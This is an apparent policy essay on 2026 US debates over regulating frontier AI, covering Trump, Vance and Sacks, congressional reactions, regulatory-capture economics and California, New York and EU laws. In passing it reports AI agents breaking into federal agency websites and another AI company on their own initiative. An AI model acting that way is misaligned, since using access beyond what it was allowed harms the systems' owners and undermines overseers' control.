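The evidence on who inside the administration wanted the order is mostly indirect. Trump told the Treasury, the national cyber director, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the federal cybersecurity agency. These assignments put Bessent's department and Cairncross's office near the centre of the work, and suggest that officials responsible for banks and networks had the strongest reasons to want early access. They are weaker evidence of who argued for the order before Trump signed it.

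Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has publicly objected to any approval regime. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names him and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as advisers to Trump, who has urged "unfettered" development. Kratsios's position is less clear. He was to help draft the law against state rules, but the commerce secretary had also reportedly asked him and one other man in April to help run the government's testing centre. Trump moved back and forth. A voluntary request may have been the only option acceptable to both him and the security officials, but that is a guess from the outcome.

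### Trump's answers in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. Trump dismissed such fears as he left Dallas on Thursday, September 10, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing that Saturday.

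Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and for "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) noted in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he gave no details of any rules he might accept.

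On Monday, Trump gave a different answer on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that AI needed only one guardrail, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He also wrote that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026).

The two answers are only partly compatible. On Sunday Trump treated guardrails as possible and perhaps reasonable, though he distrusted the people who asked for them. On Monday he wrote that the country had all it needed. The remark about existing power is a more serious argument than the one about the president's intelligence, which got the attention. If the government can already punish a developer that releases something dangerous, a new statute might add little except paperwork. Whether it can depends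 on particular statutes, and Trump did not name any.

Other Republicans were more accommodating that weekend. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, expected the officials in charge of cyber and technology policy to meet in the coming week and thought Trump would want to hear from members of Congress. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away". He wanted the industry's leaders to work it out with the government in one big meeting, and he asked people not to panic. Superville and Tang pointed out that he offered no concrete steps. Neither did Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. The Associated Press reported two days later that Johnson had largely deferred to the White House.

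At the United Nations on September 22, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI*, 2026). He promised to encourage the technology, not rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). His objection to international control is narrower than the objection in his Truth Social post, because a person can oppose international control and still support American rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues instead called on him to negotiate a formal agreement with President Xi Jinping on guardrails for frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

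### Vance and Sacks on the companies' motives

Vance told reporters on the Monday of Trump's post that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) adds that he did not name any companies or explain what he thought they hoped to gain.

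He did not rule out regulation, though. He said the administration was concerned but wanted "to make sure that we regulate smartly" and to stay ahead of China. When a reporter asked whether Congress or the administration should lead, he said the two should ideally agree, so that any rules would last and have real consensus behind them. His answer was more open to legislation than anything Trump said in those days.

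Two days later, reports appeared of an interview Vance had given to the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. In it he took a different view of motives, saying that everybody he knew had told him Amodei was earnest. "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this," he added. He still turned the request down, arguing that people who say they have built Frankenstein should stop building it and not ask for what he called a one-world governance structure.

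Vance also had a practical complaint, quoted in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He said Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool, and companies desperate for the means to defend themselves could not get access to it. The June order addressed the same problem by asking developers to help choose "trusted partners" for early access. So Vance's complaint was more about who Anthropic denied access to than about a lack of caution. A federal rule on who gets early access to dangerous models would address that complaint better than an appeal to the company's conscience.

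In a post that Superville and Tang quote, Sacks told the AI leaders that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. He argued that Amodei and the other executives set the pace of development and could slow it without the government. He preferred product liability as a remedy for harm. Constantin noted that Europe's strict liability rules were to start on December 9.

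Amodei proposed coordination because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Sacks's advice to stop partly addresses this, since he told the leaders to *agree* not to build it. But competitors who agree to restrict their output may need protection from antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government for a waiver. Sacks also told the companies to ask for nothing in return, which leaves the antitrust problem unresolved.

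### From the September accord to December

The administration had settled on a position by the end of the month. On September 29 Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House, stressed self-regulation over government rules, and signed the voluntary accord with six of the companies. Vance again spoke of working with the companies rather than regulating them. Trump also signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. He told reporters the reason was that the technology is "not artificial".

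That weekend OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three federal agencies, AFP reported, and on the Monday it cancelled the release of its latest model. These incidents gave lawmakers who wanted oversight a stronger case, but Trump and Vance did not change their position. A few days later Vance compared the alarm over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the official response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Many Republicans regard that response as a costly overreaction, and Vance presumably meant that the reaction to AI was one too.

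Democrats complained that they could not see what the government was doing. In early October they asked about the unpublished testing framework, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described their questions as part of a sustained push for answers.

Trump softened his tone in mid-October, saying at a campaign rally in Arizona that superintelligence might in certain cases prove too powerful and that the government would have to keep an eye on such cases. Kommersant interpreted this as an acceptance that AI needs some control, in *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). The statement went a little further than his remark in Ireland because he acknowledged the danger as well as the possibility of guardrails. But he did not mention a rule, an agency or a penalty, and keeping an eye on such cases is compatible with the voluntary testing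 that already existed.

Officials privately had a new grievance against Anthropic. Amodei had attended the September meeting without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post that Friday evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had completed its reviews.

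The official's anger makes most sense if a developer ought to report such incidents promptly. No federal law on frontier AI required this, and the accord was voluntary. The administration seems to have noticed the gap, because Curi also reported that the new Super Intelligence Force was developing a process for reporting incidents, which the companies did not find straightforward. An FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI was also taking shape. The administration had spent the previous month praising self-regulation, so these two forms of oversight are some evidence that events were moving officials toward supervision, even while their speeches stayed much the same.

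The speeches did stay the same on Amodei's own proposals. When Amodei published his outline in November, Sacks again called it regulatory capture.

### Members of Congress who distrust the messengers

Some of the companies' sharpest critics may well vote to regulate them. In October, Curi asked lawmakers and White House advisers about the industry's leaders and found that both parties had lost patience with them. A common complaint was that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance, and that this makes an already hard debate about rules nearly impossible.

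Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei that month to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". "Your instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse," he wrote, using the president's term for AI. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". He thought the executives were hurting their own efforts to sell AI to the public.

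Both senators criticised how the executives talk. In the remarks Curi quotes, neither said whether the risks are real or whether the government should regulate. Moreno's complaint would apply to any warning that frightened people, accurate or not.

The Democrats' objection is about power and money. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, said executives like Altman want the world to accept some bad things in exchange for the technology's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he told Curi. Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, wants his party to make an issue of the AI industry's political money and data centres, and to push aggressively to protect workers and children. He argued that Americans hate seeing Trump cosy up to tech billionaires while AI threatens their jobs.

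Murphy's advice is openly about winning elections, and Barack Obama had also urged Democrats to campaign on AI. But Murphy was worried about the technology before the 2026 campaign season. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model in an espionage campaign, he wrote that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless regulation became a national priority at once. He believed Anthropic's warning, which is consistent with his distrust of the companies now, because a company may describe a danger correctly and still be the wrong party to decide what to do about it.

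Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator, distrusts the industry on similar grounds. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres, to give democracy a chance to catch up and to keep the gains from all going to the richest. In September 2026 he invited other senators to an expert briefing. He was also due to speak at the same Washington AI conference as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump and still his ally. The Associated Press cited the pairing as an exception to the partisan divide.

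Hawley is another exception. That month he opened an investigation into OpenAI because its system had broken into another AI company on its own. An investigation lets a senator find out what happened without relying on a chief executive's essay, so it may be the most practical response for someone who distrusts the executive.

Some members of Congress don't expect it to act on AI. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment", the Associated Press reported. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, such as balancing a budget, and asked why anyone thought it would manage AI. Both men doubted that their colleagues could agree on rules, but neither was arguing against having them.

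### What separates the three answers

Trump's Truth Social post is the clearest statement that no new rules are needed, and it depends on his claim about existing powers. The Action Plan supports the more cautious view that new rules would come too early. A dangerous release that prosecutors and agencies had no power to punish would count against Trump's claim. The rapid progress of models since July 2025 already weakens the argument that it is too early for rules.

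Officials who want rules, but not the ones proposed, agree on little. Johnson wants guardrails but has not said which. Vance wants rules that Congress and the White House both support. Sacks would leave the matter to product liability, and the White House asked in March for firm duties to protect children. None of these positions includes a government power to block the training of a model, which Amodei now requests, and an administration could act on all of them without changing frontier training.

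Khanna, Murphy and Sanders object to who wrote the rules, so they could vote for a bill much like Anthropic's if legislators and independent experts had written it. They might equally prefer something stricter. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, said that OpenAI's proposals are vague and that the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it has worked with both parties and with statehouses across the country. Critics can easily check such suspicions against the text of a bill, as Anthropic found in October when its draft included pre-emption.

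Vance is hard to classify. His "Trojan horse" remark is about motive, but on the podcast he accepted that Amodei is sincere and still rejected his call for regulation, arguing that a builder who fears his own product should stop building it. By that reasoning, proof of the companies' sincerity would not persuade him to regulate them.

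## The argument that companies want rules in order to shut out rivals

Vance never explained what he thought the companies were hiding in their Trojan horse. Sacks has said several times that it hides rules that large laboratories can afford and smaller competitors cannot. Between 1971 and 1986, economists worked out most of the reasoning behind this charge, in a more careful form than the slogan, in papers on airlines, trucks, liquor and coal.

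### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate to protect the public. In his account, an industry gets rules from politicians much as it buys other goods.

Stigler asked why American oil refiners had sought import quotas rather than cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that every new refiner would claim a share of a cash subsidy, while a quota could keep its value for existing firms. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms. His best example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and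 had not allowed a single new trunk line, or major long-distance carrier, since its creation in 1938.

Sam Peltzman explained in ProMarket (2021) that voters put up with this because a small group of producers can organise and consumers mostly cannot. Frontier AI only partly fits that description. There are few developers, but there are also few companies and investors opposing strict rules, and these opponents have spent more money. Much of the conflict is between producers, so the winner is harder to predict.

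Stigler's most famous line also goes too far, as another ProMarket essay argued on the article's fiftieth anniversary. Stigler himself found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which complicates the popular version of his theory, in which regulation always favours the giants. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Legislators who exempt start-ups from an AI law are doing roughly what Stigler would have expected.

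In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle (1983) explained how rules of this kind win public support. He had joined a White House economic council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators about costs, but found that many already knew a good deal of economics and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing expensive rules. He compared the supporters of such rules to the supporters of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought these alliances did best when the law addressed a serious public worry, as there was about alcohol.

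Yandle's theory doesn't require anyone to lie. The Baptists are sincere, and Sunday closing may really reduce drinking. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One simplification matters for AI companies, which is that the theory treats the Baptists and the bootleggers as different people. An AI company can be both, with a safety team that fears the technology and a finance department that likes how regulation would affect competitors.

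### Capturing a regulator and backing a helpful rule

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. People now use it in two senses. In the narrow sense, an industry gains control of an existing regulator, for example by hiring its officials or supplying its experts. In the wider sense, a company supports a new rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, though the officials who enforce the rule may be honest.

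Sacks's charge is mainly of the wider kind. No federal agency has the power to license or block frontier models, so the companies have no regulator of that sort to capture yet. Fixed terms, published decisions and limits on moving between agency and industry can help keep a regulator honest, but they do nothing about a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow, because even an honest regulator will enforce it as written. Legislators have to deal with that problem when they draft the rule.

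### When a costly rule is profitable

A rule that raises a company's costs can still increase its profits. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, set out the conditions with a model of one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a regulation raises everyone's costs. The small firms produce less, or some of them close, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm is better off if the price rises by more than its own average cost, measured at the output it was already selling. In total dollars:

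**price rise × the firm's output > the firm's own added cost**

This is a sufficient condition, since the firm can usually increase its profit further by adjusting its output. The strategy also costs less than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

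The size of the price rise depends on how buyers and small firms respond. Let *m* be the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and *s* the dominant firm's market share. Let *d* measure how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and *f* how sharply the small firms expand. For a small change, with the dominant firm's output held steady, the model gives:

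**price rise = m ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × f))**

With *s* and *d* both at 0.5 and *f* at 1, the price rises by half of *m*. A rule that adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $1. If buyers can easily switch to something else, *d* is large, the price hardly rises, and the rule only adds to the dominant firm's costs. AI customers can switch to open models, which anyone may download and run. A laboratory that wanted to profit from regulation would therefore want the rules to cover those models too, which helps explain why the developers of open models are so suspicious.

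The formula covers costs that grow with each unit sold. An annual audit is a fixed cost, so it gives a laboratory no reason to charge more for the next query. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps the large firm if it drives small competitors out or discourages new ones from starting. Salop and Scheffman allowed for both possibilities, but anyone who accuses a company of using fixed costs in this way has to show that one of them is likely.

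#### An invented example

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

| Company | Annual revenue | Duty as a share of revenue, no exemption | The same, with firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mid-sized challenger | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
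| Firm just under the line | $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| Start-up | $40 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the start-up almost certainly closes or sells itself to a larger company. The laboratory would recover its $20 million if it could raise prices by a tenth of one percent without losing sales, but the start-up was too small for its disappearance to affect prices much. The laboratory might instead win the start-up's customers. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, it would need $40 million in new sales to break even, so it would have to win every customer the start-up had.

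So the laboratory gains little if the duty drives one small company out of business. It gains more if the duty drives out dozens, or the one that would have become a serious competitor in five years. The second possibility is more worrying and harder to prove, because nobody can show which small company would have grown.

With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing and stays in business. The laboratory still pays $20 million, but no small competitor has left, so there is no reason for prices to rise. If we consider only competition from start-ups, the laboratory has asked for a rule that costs it money.

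Another $20 million in sales would take the firm with $490 million in revenue over the exemption threshold and bring a $20 million bill. If half of each extra dollar is profit, the firm has to pass $530 million before it is better off than it was at $490 million. It might turn customers away, or accept a buyout offer from the large laboratory. The challenger at $600 million already pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the laboratory does. An exemption that protects new companies can therefore penalise those that are catching up, which probably worry a large laboratory more. A duty that rose gradually with revenue would remove most of this effect.

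### How Sacks has made the charge

Sacks first made the charge prominently in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

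That reply answers only part of the argument. Stigler observed that butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has an incentive to encourage start-ups that build products on its Claude models and to suppress those that train their own models or adapt open ones.

Sacks turned to the second group in July 2026, when he discussed on the *All-In* podcast the accusation that Chinese developers had built their open models with stolen American technology. He said that treating those models as tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his two examples of American companies that had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5: Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati,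 and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The examples show that American firms depend on such models, but not whether the accusation of theft is true. A policy against stolen technology would also have a purpose even if Anthropic profited from it.

In September, after the first pacing essay, he accused the laboratories of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", Constantin reported. He also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The complaint about METR is the closest to an allegation of regulatory capture in the narrow sense, because METR would do part of a regulator's work as an evaluator.

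His criticism of Anthropic's draft bill in October was more moderate, and was about which companies the bill should cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be "reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

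Sacks made the economic argument most clearly on November 30. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, especially when a lab sells a single family of models. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the same duties would not work at all for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use. He also attacked a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models require, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

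His most useful addition is the remark about model families. If the law requires an assessment for each model, a laboratory with one family can spread the cost over all its sales, while a firm that makes 200 custom models for 200 clients might have to pay for 200 assessments. That depends on how the law is drafted, particularly whether it counts a lightly adapted model as a new one and whether it exempts the small firm. Anthropic's June framework exempted companies below a revenue and spending threshold, so a small firm would be at risk mostly if it grew past the threshold or the law later changed.

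### Investors, open-model developers and critics on the left

Venture capitalists were making this argument before Sacks joined the government. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm now helps to fund Leading the Future, used Yandle's terms in an essay defending AI. He described some chief executives as bootleggers who hoped for "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. The same reasoning about motives applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, and to Sacks, who has also invested in them, because investors in small AI companies may profit when the government doesn't regulate those companies.

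Developers of open models have a more specific fear, that giving regulators the power to reverse a release would favor companies that run their models on their own servers, even if the same rule applied to everyone. Those companies can withdraw a model if a regulator objects, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. When Senator Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers two years later, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to regulate open models out of existence.

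Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, made a similar argument in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He imagined makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reached the market. A ten-person start-up, he wrote, cannot staff the compliance work that Anthropic can. That is true if a rule has no exemption for small companies, but he did not discuss what such an exemption would change.

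The columnist Erick Erickson added a comparison with lawsuits in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). An audit costs a large company little relative to its size, he argued, while liability grows with the harm its products do, so Anthropic would naturally prefer audits. In September this was a fair point about an essay that left liability out. It became weaker in November, when Amodei wrote that following the rules should not protect a company from negligence claims. Erickson also considered Meta the competitor most exposed to new rules. Fixed costs cannot be the reason, because by his own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Its exposure comes from its open models. (Erickson disclosed that Claude had written most of the column, which is a good joke but no evidence about Anthropic's motives.)

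Gregory Lyakhov, another contributor to the same site, argued in *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026) that regulation offers companies a different benefit. If officials approve a model and something goes wrong, the company can point to the approval. Lyakhov reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had also asked whether new regulation combined with special antitrust treatment would protect established companies. Ferguson's doubts have some practical importance because his agency would help enforce antitrust law against any agreement between companies to slow down.

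Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, called Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". His main objection was that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. For example, he argued that if the embedded evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He thinks bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

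Karpf wants the government to have more power over the companies, and he cited Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Sacks looks at much the same evidence but wants no approval regime. A person can therefore fully accept the charge of regulatory capture and still not know whether the government should regulate less or regulate without the companies' help.

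### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The rules would benefit the companies that ask for them, by costing their rivals more.
2. The companies know this.
3. That is why they ask.
4. So the rules are bad for the public.

The first step holds for some rules but not others. A fixed duty on every developer would favour the largest, while a duty on the largest alone would not, though it might still favour them over mid-sized challengers. Amodei relied on this difference in an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies down while helping smaller competitors, and that his preferred form of pacing would hold back only the very best models. He thought the idea that "regulation" always means "capture" was Silicon Valley shorthand for something more complicated.

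He is right that a limit on the leading models disadvantages the leader in some ways. But an industry-wide limit would also make it harder for a challenger to overtake the leader quickly, and companies that no longer have to race can spend less. This is what Sacks means by a cartel. It differs from raising rivals' costs because the members of a cartel profit together, while a company that raises its rivals' costs profits at their expense. Salop and Scheffman recognised both cases. They showed that a cost increase for everyone can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter and buyers have few alternatives, and in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) they remarked that such conduct may be closer to collusion than to predation. Sacks made both charges in the same September post, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. For instance, a revenue exemption addresses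 the complaint about start-ups but not possible collusion among their largest competitors.

The record of the other large companies also counts against the argument's first step, that strict rules reliably help large companies. Google and Meta could afford almost any audit, yet both opposed SB 1047, which exempted developers of cheaper models. They may have expected other costs from the bill, such as lawsuits, to outweigh any advantage over small firms. In that case, the net benefit to large companies was never as obvious as the slogan implies.

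The second step, that the companies know they benefit, is harder to dispute. Altman asked senators to spare small companies as early as 2023, and Amodei openly discusses the effect on competitors. People who design exemptions know what a rule would do without them. But the companies can only know that they benefit if they do benefit, so this step is no stronger than the first.

The third step is a claim about motive, and it does not follow from the first two. A surgeon who recommends an operation earns a fee from it, but the patient may still need it. Vance and Karpf both distrust Amodei's request, yet both believe he means what he says about the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks proposed a test, telling the laboratories to slow down without waiting for the government or else "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".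 Mixed motives are probably common. A company might ask for rules mainly out of fear and still favor whichever way of reducing the danger hurts it least.

#### Why the last step fails on its own

Even if the first three steps are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule can benefit both its sponsor and the public. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman, who restated Stigler's theory in a milder form, uses drug approval as an example of a rule that may improve health on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Hardly anyone would abolish drug testing just because large drug companies can tolerate it. Peltzman's other example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks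 safer and led many small banks to close.

Suppose the $20 million duty drives out enough competitors for the invented laboratory to raise its prices by 0.5%. Its customers pay an extra $100 million a year, and the laboratory keeps $80 million of that after paying for its audits. Suppose the rule also reduces the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls by $200 million a year, twice the extra amount customers pay. The laboratory has profited from its lobbying and the public is better off, even if the owners of the closed start-ups are not. If the audits reduced the chance only to 1.8%, the expected saving would be $40 million and the rule would leave the public worse off, although the laboratory's profit, and presumably its motive, would be the same.

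In Salop and Scheffman's 1986 model, a cost-raising strategy can raise or lower total welfare, because production may shift from a high-cost firm to a low-cost one. In 1983 they noted that customers can gain even at a higher price if the measure also makes the product more valuable to them, as a safety standard might. If it raises cost and price without increasing demand, they wrote, total welfare surely falls within the market they studied. Neither paper accounts for accidents that injure people who never bought the product, and protecting those people is the main reason for regulating frontier AI.

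The missing premise is about the rule's effects. Reaching the fourth step requires showing that the harm to competition is greater than the gain in safety, or that a different rule would give the same safety with less harm. Sacks comes close to the second argument when he says that liability would work better, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic asked for rules.

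### How self-interest shapes the details

Defenders of the capture argument can make a stronger reply than insisting on the fourth step. They can concede that a rule's aim is sound but argue that self-interest shapes details such as who is exempt, who chooses the inspector, and what counts as a violation. Legislators usually vote on a specific text rather than a general aim, and the companies' lawyers often know that text better than anyone else involved.

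Stigler's evidence on trucks supports this reply well, because both a public purpose and private interests shaped the same rules. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. Stigler compared the limits across states. States with better roads allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, which fits a concern about road damage. But states also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried goods mostly over long distances and so had less to fear from truckers. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

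Texas and Louisiana went further. They limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and could therefore compete with the railway, to a load of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A given load does the same damage to the road however many stations the truck serves, so concern for the road cannot explain the difference.

That comparison suggests checking an AI bill for provisions that its stated aim cannot explain. An exemption for small companies is some evidence against a plan to destroy start-ups, though a legislator should check whether it penalizes companies for growing. Requiring a separate assessment for every custom model would be suspicious if the models differed only slightly. The clause in Anthropic's October draft that let evaluators certify themselves is hard to explain as a safety measure, since it makes the inspection less reliable.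 It would also have made compliance easier for small firms, so it fits a wish for light supervision better than a plan to raise rivals' costs. A legislator could strike that clause and keep the testing requirement without first determining Amodei's motives.

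## Evidence on whether rules for frontier AI would protect the largest firms

The capture argument starts from the claim that rules for frontier AI would cost smaller rivals more than the companies asking for the rules. This claim can be tested against the rules that California, New York and the European Union have already written. The two state laws cost so little to follow that they can hardly protect anyone from competition. The European law requires more and gives small companies less relief. Older regulation has also sometimes hurt small firms in ways that an exemption would not have prevented.

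### Whom the existing laws cover

All three laws use the computing power that went into training a model to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. The two American laws also use revenue.

| Law | Computing operations in training | Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
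| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | More than 10^25 | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes a few light duties on every developer above the computing threshold. The developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

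Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to these larger companies. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, to give AI auditors time to get established, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law does not require audits.

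New York copied most of this. The main differences, according to the law firm Davis Polk, include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator every two years and pay a share of the cost of overseeing them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature first set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

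The EU has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Commission presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can place a model below that threshold in the top tier if it is as capable as the leading ones.

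The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. A start-up with no revenue has the same duties as Google if its model is in the top tier. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, which is harsher on small companies. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to 37.5% of it, while a company with €20 billion could be fined at most 3%. The Commission may impose a smaller fine, but investors have to consider the maximum.

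### Compliance costs and training costs

The best available estimate of the cost of complying with a frontier AI law is weak. It comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. The paper used several leading language models to read the original RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, which used a similar method on other rules, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable".

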